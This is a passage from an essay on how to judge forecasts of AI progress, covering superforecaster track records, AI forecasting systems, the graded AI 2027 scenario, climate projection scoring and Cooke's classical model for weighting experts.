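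The forecasts for FrontierMath and for a benchmark of machine-learning research were almost exact. However, the survey opened just before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and some people answered after seeing o3's results, which were 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-Bench Verified. Respondents volunteered through a newsletter and social media, so they were probably unusually interested in fast progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

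Even this group expected only half the revenue the companies earned. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew nearly fivefold. They also overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who think about AI every day assume that others soon will too.

Other forecasts that AI would have little effect have held up. Most forecasters expected no large change in employment or GDP by late 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, notes there has been none. Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of growth in AI research. Of the 111 questions Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers.

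Prominent people often predict AI abilities too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five widely publicised predictions that had been settled by August 2026. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true on time. The other four missed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and the site deliberately picks the most publicised ones. But they are a reminder that a forecaster could not have done well simply by believing whoever expected the fastest progress.

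### Should the minister defer to superforecasters?

These results have led to a dispute over how much weight to give superforecasters' opinions on AI. People who would give them little weight argue that a record earns trust only in its own subject. A mathematician deserves trust on a surprising theorem because other mathematicians can check proofs, and those who keep making mistakes don't become leading mathematicians. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on short-range questions about world politics. Sempere considers them an imperfect fit for long-range questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that their skill may not carry over to another field.

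Defenders of superforecasters reply that critics keep citing a few questions on which superforecasters did badly. Benchmarks are a narrow subject, and superforecasters did better on the tournament's climate questions, which critics rarely mention. Few AI questions have resolved, and their outcomes are correlated, so a dozen misses may amount to one or two independent mistakes. This is a fair objection to treating each benchmark as new evidence, and it is why the factor of 65 above is much too high.

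Correlation is a weaker excuse when forecasters repeat a mistake. A forecaster surprised by AI in 2022 could have expected faster progress in 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that in the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The panel began after that experiment, and its superforecasters made the same error. Someone with good general forecasting habits should have noticed this pattern.

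A better defence is that the biggest questions about AI require much more than knowledge of AI. For example, how soon AI changes most jobs depends on what AI systems can do, but also on regulation, investment and how quickly companies reorganise their work. No one has a track record across all these subjects. AI experts may know one of them very well and be overconfident about the rest.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The essay's technical forecasts, such as that chatbots would develop into agents, mostly came true, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo, who shares much of Kokotajlo's approach, thinks people like them did well on AI's abilities by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously. Politics has few such lines, so skill in forecasting AI progress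 may transfer to politics no better than it does in the other direction.

The minister can consult different groups for different questions. People with a record of forecasting AI benchmarks are better placed to predict what AI systems will be able to do in 2028, and superforecasters may be better placed to predict whether parliament will restrict the use of AI. The date of AGI, defined as a technical ability, is mostly a question for the AI forecasters, though neither group has a record on anything so far ahead.

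### Were the methods at fault?

A superforecaster could forecast AI badly because they lack facts about it, use a good method carelessly, or use a method that does not suit the subject. The minister needs to know which, because missing facts are easy to supply, but an unsuitable method is a reason to look elsewhere for forecasts.

Some forecasts were wrong because the forecasters lacked relevant facts. When the 2022 participants forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, the median was $35 million for superforecasters and $65 million for experts. One argument for low figures was that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Continuing a flat trend is reasonable, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released months later, had already cost more than $100 million. This case fits Goldman's idea of conditional reliability, because the reasoning could have been sound even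 though the input was out of date.

But the tournament also gave superforecasters a chance to fill such gaps. They debated with AI experts for weeks and raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark, but their final forecasts were still lower than the experts'. They had heard the relevant facts and gave them less weight than the experts did.

Other forecasts missed because people used methods carelessly. Todd's early misreading of small rises in benchmark scores was an error in how he extrapolated, so it isn't a reason to avoid extrapolation. In the AI Digest survey, many of those who gave a reason for their Cybench forecast did not extend the past trend in scores. They said that the test looked hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on cyberattack tasks for fear of scrutiny. The median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low.

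The habit of expecting little to change is different, because the method itself failed to transfer to AI. It works in world politics because most governments survive the year and most crises end without war. A forecaster who applied it to AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2026 would have been wrong nearly every time, even with perfect information about current scores. Norton would predict this kind of failure, since the method's success depended on a fact about politics that is false of benchmark scores.

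None of this shows that extrapolation is the best method for AI. No one has given superforecasters the same facts and randomly assigned some to extend trends and others to start from comparison cases. The misses are evidence against relying on a general reputation for accuracy, but without such an experiment they are weak evidence about which of a superforecaster's techniques would work on AI.

### AI systems as forecasters

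AI systems are now among the best forecasters on ordinary questions, and in some ways they are easier to study than people. A researcher can specify an AI forecaster exactly, rerun it on the same evidence, and test it on thousands of questions without fatigue affecting the results. An AI forecaster is therefore much closer to a fully specified method than a person is.

In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes questions about politics, economics and sport, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that models were improving by 0.016 a year and used linear extrapolation to project parity in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several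 AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. This is a small success for extrapolation on an AI question, although the interval around the original estimate ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, which weakens the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some questions supposed to require judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems partly copy prediction markets, since one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but these objections are reasonable.

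Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having people and AI bots answer the same new questions. A score of zero means its ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The last two gaps could easily be due to chance. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

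In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks that AI systems forecast well because they can research past cases thoroughly. One system, built by a company De Neufville works with, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia, and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. A person would often have to rely on intuition instead. If this explanation is right, AI forecasters should have less of an advantage on questions with few past cases, and there are no past cases of AGI.

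Scientific progress appears to be harder for AI models to forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances. They scored the models on advances published after the models' training data ended. When the models had to pick which of four approaches would lead to a result, the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time. When they had to say whether a described result would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time. No model did better than 53% on these questions, which is below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored.

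One question, for example, was whether researchers would find a certain kind of drug that strengthens opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 rated this unlikely by December 2025 and predicted November 2029, but researchers published the result in December 2025. On average, GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months too late, and those of the older GPT-4o were about three years too late.

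Part of this lateness comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. Every advance had happened by March 2026, so a model could be years too late but hardly ever years too early. The yes-or-no questions are better evidence, because they mix real results with altered versions that did not occur. They are also very specific, though, and an expert might find them equally hard to guess. Still, models that can explain how a discovery might work evidently can't use that understanding to tell whether it is about to happen. The same may be true of people who understand how AI systems work.

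Even within ordinary forecasting, success on one type of question has not guaranteed success on another. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing AI systems on a strategy game, because researchers can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed and compare the results.

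The long record of AI systems that make forecasts therefore raises the same question for the minister as the economist's record on solar panels. Testing these systems on another 10,000 questions about elections and prices would hardly narrow the range for AI. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best of these systems have underestimated it, just as people have.

A hindcast, which tests a forecaster on past events using only older documents, may not show how well AI systems forecast AI progress. If researchers in 2026 asked a recently trained system to forecast the benchmark scores of 2024, it would probably have learned those scores already, and a search tool could also reveal them by accident. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, warns that such leaks can make tests on resolved questions misleading. Researchers could use an older model that has never seen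 the answers, but it would be a much weaker forecaster than the one they want to test. For now, AI systems have to build a record on AI progress at the same speed as people, by making forecasts and waiting for the outcomes.

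## Do accurate short-range AI forecasts support long-range ones?

Many forecasts about AI have now resolved, but most were made only a few months to two years ahead. The economist's date is ten years away. The minister can learn something about that date from resolved forecasts only if horizon transfer holds.

Sarma and colleagues sensibly warn against assuming that accurate short-range AI forecasts support long-range ones, but their warning rests on reasoning, not an experiment. Questions about AGI are also vaguer than questions about next year's test scores, so forecasters could fail at them because people disagree about what counts as general intelligence, rather than because the questions look further ahead.

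A clearer reason for doubt is that bad habits can score well on short-range questions. Sempere points out that predicting no change works well until something changes. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year, and another says 0%. There is a 67% chance that the first 20 years pass without a catastrophe, in which case the second forecaster will have the better record. But the first will correctly put the chance of one within 50 years at 64%, while the second will still say 0%.

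Extending a fast trend has the same weakness. If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, a forecaster who always extends it by one year will usually be right, but the trend has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The forecasters who did best on AI between 2024 and 2026 mostly extended trends, so their good record may be little evidence that they can forecast 2036 accurately.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

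The most closely watched attempt to get from short-range results to long-range dates concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It describes how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The team chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that the team expected real progress to be somewhat slower.

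In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast actual progress is compared with the scenario, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario to match. A pace of 100% means progress is exactly as fast as in the scenario.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), starting from 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
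| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged within categories first, so that each category counted equally. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they gave these figures less weight because seven of the 15 were about computing power. They were more uncertain about what a given amount of computing would achieve than about how much of it companies would have. That is a good reason, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen how to average before seeing the results.

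They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in what they counted, since the August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-Bench miss. The scenario's description of coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but its prediction that China would bring its AI projects together under state direction in mid-2026 had not come true.

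In the scenario, AI automates all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, at 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these periods would be 32 and 51 months (21 and 33 divided by 0.65).

| Assumed pace | AI automates all coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
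| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The range of 70–90% in the August grading therefore leaves nearly a year of uncertainty about superintelligence, even if the method is sound.

Outsiders broadly agreed that AI-2027's early predictions had done well. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in September 2025 that reality was about a month behind the scenario, though it noted that the early predictions were the easiest to verify. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had expected slower progress, wrote a year after the scenario was published that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to what had happened.

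### The part of the scenario that 2025 could not test

The division assumes that one pace applies to the whole scenario. But people did most AI research in 2025, while in the scenario's 2027, AI systems do more and more of it. Each improvement helps them make the next one faster. A forecaster who expects this process to accelerate rapidly and one who expects it to stall for lack of computing power could have made identical predictions for 2025. If so, the 2025 results can't show which of them is more likely to be right about later years.

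Second Thoughts similarly objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's "uplift", the amount by which it speeds up AI research, was only 17% of the predicted level. An apparent reply from one of the scenario's authors pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research either.

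In November 2026, AI's effect on the pace of AI progress, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario, moved ahead of it. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

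The team used three methods to forecast when AI would automate coding, based on task length, revenue and uplift. In August all three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for confidence. But the model's forecasts proved badly wrong by November, only a short time later.

The surprise could still be partly measurement error, since METR's estimate is uncertain, covers only one company and rests mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

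Even if the estimate is right, it does not show how long the acceleration will last, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if AI doubles the overall rate of progress without adding computing power, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speedup must be the square of the search's speedup, so a search two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

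Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so AI must give them more and more help just to keep progress at its new speed, and more still to make it accelerate. Cotra thinks the help may already amount to a factor of ten, and expects it to keep growing by default. The dispute over 2027 is mainly about whether it will grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, and accurate predictions of benchmark scores in 2025 provide almost no evidence about that.

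Forecasters who accept METR's findings still disagree about timing. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, though their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the dates.

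Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that his median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November his forecasts moved earlier again. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, and a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next change should have made it already. But if a few months of news can move a date by a year or more, the minister should not treat any one version as precise.

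Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to learn from a forecast before its outcome is known. In 2025, his median forecast for AI that could outperform the best human coders was 2030. His model gave December 2028, but he chose a later date because he suspected that the model had unknown flaws. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date and that he was glad he had adjusted. By November, he expected AI to surpass human researchers, a harder task than coding, in 2027.

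### How far ahead have people forecast well?

Evidence from other subjects is limited. In his 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

A later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023), scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would have their borders redrawn over 5, 10 and 25 years. This was an easier task because these things rarely change. Sempere reports that the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07, where zero is perfect.

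Even a score as low as 0.07 can be achieved without skill. If 7% of the possible changes had happened, a person who answered "0%" to every question would have scored 0.07. Comparing specialists with generalists is more informative. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell more quickly with time on borders than on nuclear weapons.

This gives the minister a modest reason to think that short-range skill can extend to longer forecasts. Forecasters who do no better than outsiders over a year are unlikely to do better over ten. However, the study dealt with slow changes. A country's nuclear programme can take decades, while the best AI systems can go out of date within months.

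Luke Muehlhauser looked for broader evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy. He examined past exercises in forecasting at least ten years ahead and concluded that they taught him little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. Most also lacked a simple baseline, such as assuming no change, to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult. So the evidence for long-range forecasting is poor partly because good tests are lacking, which doesn't show that such forecasts fail.

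Technology forecasts are closer to the economist's task. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reported that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of them to be good forecasts that came true in time, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the difference to steady, long-lasting trends in the underlying technologies, such as the falling cost of computing.

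Kahn and Wiener's forecast looked 33 years ahead and did well in computing, the field closest to AI. But it was one list by two people, and the panel had to interpret loosely worded predictions. Kahn and Wiener also called all 100 innovations very likely, so they were badly overconfident outside computing and apparently did not know where their method would work.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The minister wants to know when, so this favours the economist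 over the engineer, although the advantage may be smaller for a technology that nobody has built yet.

### Judging an open forecast by its method

When a forecast can't be scored yet, one could check how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried this for AI with their collection of 95 predictions. More than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they came from.

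Armstrong and Sotala used work by the psychologist James Shanteau to explain why experts' predicted dates looked no different from other people's. Experts tend to develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who predict the arrival of AGI do neither.

They and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh then proposed a scheme for assessing predictions whose outcomes are not yet known (*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, 2014). An assessor first identifies the kind of claim, such as a date or a plan for building AI. The next step is to identify the method behind it, for instance expert judgement, comparison with past cases, or a model that extends a pattern without explaining its cause, and to consider how reliable that method usually is. The engineer's date would count as expert judgement and the economist's as an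 extended pattern.

This is close to what the economist is asking the minister to do. Its weakness is that the categories are broad enough to group careful extrapolations with careless ones. The 95 predictions were mostly informal opinions, so their failure is stronger evidence against the engineer's method than against the economist's.

The blogger Dan Luu had a similar aim in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022), where he scored old predictions to learn which methods to trust in current writing about the distant future. Luu started with well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and every one whose predictions were old enough to check had a poor record. Many had applied a favourite big idea, such as environmental collapse or the idea that Moore's law matters most, to subjects they knew only superficially, and whether the big idea was right made little difference to their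 accuracy. They also rarely examined their past mistakes.

For comparison, Luu chose from memory people who had predicted well. They knew their subjects deeply and had learned from their errors. As Luu acknowledged, choosing them this way could bias the comparison, because a person may remember accurate forecasters partly for these qualities.

Holden Karnofsky was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He relied on a study by the research firm Arb, which had scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky thought Asimov and Clarke had done reasonably well and Heinlein badly. This mixed record is enough to answer the view he was responding to, that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but it doesn't show that a particular long-range forecast deserves trust, which was Luu's concern. Sempere considered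 Luu's review the more thorough of the two.

The result can also depend on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 right or essentially right, but volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of them true. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, though they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and reported unfavorable results. By Luu's standards, they do well on learning from mistakes and knowing the subject. But the later part of their scenario depends heavily on one big idea, that AI will speed up its own development.

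### Can medium-range tests close the gap?

Defenders of long-range AI forecasts can reply that forecasters can move from one year to ten in stages. If a method has worked over one year, they can test it over two years, then four, and each success extends the range over which people have reason to trust it.

The tests must use forecasts that stay fixed until their target date. A weather forecaster who is right about tomorrow every day for a year has not shown any ability to forecast the weather a year ahead, because each new forecast starts from that morning's weather. Similarly, ten successful one-year forecasts of AI progress do not show that a forecaster can predict progress ten years ahead. An error in the estimated slope of a technology trend causes larger forecast errors at longer horizons, and a forecaster who updates the trend every year never sees most of that growth in error.

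Some older AI forecasts meet this condition. Alexander wrote that someone who read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* without checking its date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That is impressive, because most people did badly at that range. But readers remember the essay partly because it succeeded, and they have forgotten many other people who wrote about the future of AI in 2021. The essay also described AI that improved through human research, so its success does not test the stage of *AI 2027* in which AI speeds up its own progress.

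A medium-range test can expose an error in a forecast long before the forecast date, as it did for Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Alexander's retrospective on the report, quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, found that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and the second to a 243-fold one. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

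Long tests of forecasts about modern AI will remain scarce for years. The period from 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough, to 2026 fits seven separate two-year tests but only one ten-year test. Other technologies can supply more ten-year tests, but to use them the economist would also have to argue that errors in AI forecasts grow with time at about the same rate as errors in, say, forecasts of chip prices.

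Some views of AI's future may also offer no useful tests along the way. Sempere notes that people who expect AI to suddenly turn against humanity often lack strong enough views about the next few years to bet on them. If two views predict the same events until the disaster, medium-range tests can't show which is right.

The economist and the engineer do not have this excuse, because their dates imply different things about the next few years. The economist could write down now how much the growth in task length should slow by 2028, or which jobs AI will still fail at, and the engineer could make predictions about the same things. If task lengths are still doubling every few months in 2028 and AI is taking over whole jobs, the case for 2036 will already have failed.

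## How do other fields judge forecasts that cannot yet be checked?

The minister may have to commit money before any of these results arrive. Climate scientists and safety engineers often face the same problem and have developed ways to judge a forecast before its outcome is known.

### Scoring old climate projections

A climate model calculates future temperatures from physics, such as how much heat carbon dioxide traps and how quickly the oceans absorb that heat. Modellers test it with hindcasts, which compare the model's results for past years with recorded temperatures. Hindcasts can make a model look better than it is, because modellers sometimes adjust its uncertain parts to fit those same records. Old projections avoid this problem, since the people who made them could not have seen the temperatures that followed.

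*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten matched the later warming within the margin of error, four were too warm and three were too cool.

A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would emit. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that some old models assumed a carbon dioxide level of 450 parts per million by 2020, which was too high. Even perfect physics would have given the wrong temperature. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated how strongly each model's temperature responded to a given push:

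implied warming = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, and Δ*F* is the change in forcing, the extra heating that human activity causes, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. If the temperature rose by 0.5°C while forcing rose by 1 watt, the implied warming from a doubling would be 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

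The climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection shows the difference between an error in a model and an error in its inputs. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics still cite it as a failure. But the scenario assumed that forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming, would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21% that the forcing can't explain, which is within the margin of error.

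Scoring the two parts separately can also show when a projection was right by luck. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature but 0.41 for the response of temperature to forcing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The model probably overestimated the warming from a given forcing because it ignored the time oceans take to heat up. But it also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so the two errors cancelled out.

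The average score was 0.69 on both measures. The 17 projections are not independent tests, because three came from Hansen's 1988 model and all of them concern the planet's average temperature. The early ones are still impressive, because scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, and an analyst who simply extended the recent trend would have forecast no warming. Physics gave modellers a reason to expect warming despite that trend.

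AI researchers could score forecasts the same way. An old AI forecast usually contains a guess about how much computing power companies will buy and a claim about how much AI will improve as a result. Researchers could replace the guess with the actual figure and score only the claim, much as Lafond and colleagues used actual production figures when scoring Wright's law. That would test the forecast's conditional reliability.

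An AI version of the climate test would be weaker, for two reasons. First, forecasters have no accepted theory of how far scaling laws will hold. Second, climate modellers can treat emissions as an outside input because people decide how much to emit, but if AI speeds up AI research, its abilities help determine how fast the inputs grow, and researchers can't separate the two as neatly. The minister also wants a date, so someone still has to forecast the spending.

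### What a test can establish

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of trying to confirm the model as a whole, because every model simplifies. A model may predict the planet's average temperature well and be useless for predicting rainfall in one valley. The results for the 17 projections support only the first use.

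The minister should therefore decide how the date will be used before asking whether the economist's method is good enough. If the budget would be the same for any date between 2030 and 2042, a method whose dates are typically wrong by four years may be adequate. But the minister could not use that method to choose the year to open a new agency.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz took a stricter position in *Science* in 1994. They argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of an open system, one whose inputs are never fully known and which outside events can disturb. Different models can fit the same observations equally well, and errors can cancel out, as they did for Mitchell. A good match therefore only partly confirms a model, though more matches with more varied data confirm it further.

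AI progress is an open system too, since a war, a chip shortage or a new law could change its course. But lack of complete proof isn't a reason to ignore a forecast. The climate is also an open system, yet most old projections of it were good enough to be useful.

Tim Palmer and colleagues proposed in 2008 that scientists could use seasonal forecasts to correct long-range climate forecasts. Both come from similar models, but meteorologists can check seasonal forecasts every few months. Suppose that when a model gives a 90% chance of a wet winter in some region, one follows only 60% of the time. Its probabilities for a wetter climate there in 2100 are probably overconfident too, so scientists should move them closer to the probabilities they would have given without the model.

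Seasonal forecasts can help test long-range climate projections because next winter's rain and the rain of 2100 share some causes, such as the way winds and clouds respond to a warm ocean. A poor seasonal record is a reason to doubt the long-range projection, but a good record is weaker evidence in its favour because ice sheets and other slow parts of the climate hardly matter within a season.

The economist could apply the same correction. If the economist's 90% ranges for next year's AI results contain the truth only 60% of the time, the range for 2036 should be wider too. The minister would have less reason to be reassured by a good one-year record, because AI's effect on its own development has had little time to affect the forecasts scored so far.

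### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Engineers often need numbers that neither data nor models can supply, so they have to ask experts. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for this, which he called the classical model. Analysts have since used it for many questions, including ones about ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and invasive fish.

The experts first answer "seed questions" from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them.

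Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula for what Cooke calls statistical accuracy:

1 − *F*(2*n* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

Here *n* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell into interval *i*, *pᵢ* is the expected share, and *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

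A second score, informativeness, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the product.

Suppose the minister asks the economist, the engineer and a superforecaster ten seed questions. The table shows how many true answers fell into each interval, along with made-up informativeness values.

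| Expert | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Superforecaster | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

The engineer gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. A well-calibrated expert would perform this badly about once in 550 attempts. Narrow ranges can't make up for this, because experts often differ in statistical accuracy by a factor of thousands but in informativeness by much less.

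The analyst then applies the weights to the question nobody can answer yet. If the economist gives AGI by 2036 a 50% chance, the superforecaster 20% and the engineer 95%, the simple average is 55% and the weighted average is 46%.

Nane and Cooke note that the formula is a poor approximation with only ten questions, although it can still detect large differences between experts, which are common.

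### Do the weights improve the answer?

There is a strong case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

It is harder to tell whether weighting beats a simple average, because analysts rarely learn the true answer to the main question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore compared the two on the seed questions from the same 33 studies. When they set the weights and scored the result on the same questions, weighting beat the simple average in 32 studies. This comparison favours weighting, so they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%. Weighting then won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by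 luck about once in a thousand times.

The score was the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness. The weighted combination scored higher than the simple average only because it was about twice as informative; its statistical accuracy was about 75% as high. It would give the minister a narrower but somewhat less well calibrated range of dates. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable number, but a minister who mainly fears being surprised by an early date might prefer the wider range.

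Robert Clemen was the first critic to ask how the method performed on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to more studies and found a significant advantage for weighting in a set of 28, but none when they extended the set to 40.

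Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting, and gave the example of a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done four times as well as the second. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the tester then scores it on the removed toss, which was tails. The reverse happens when the tester removes a head, so the weighted forecast looks bad every time even though nothing is wrong with it.

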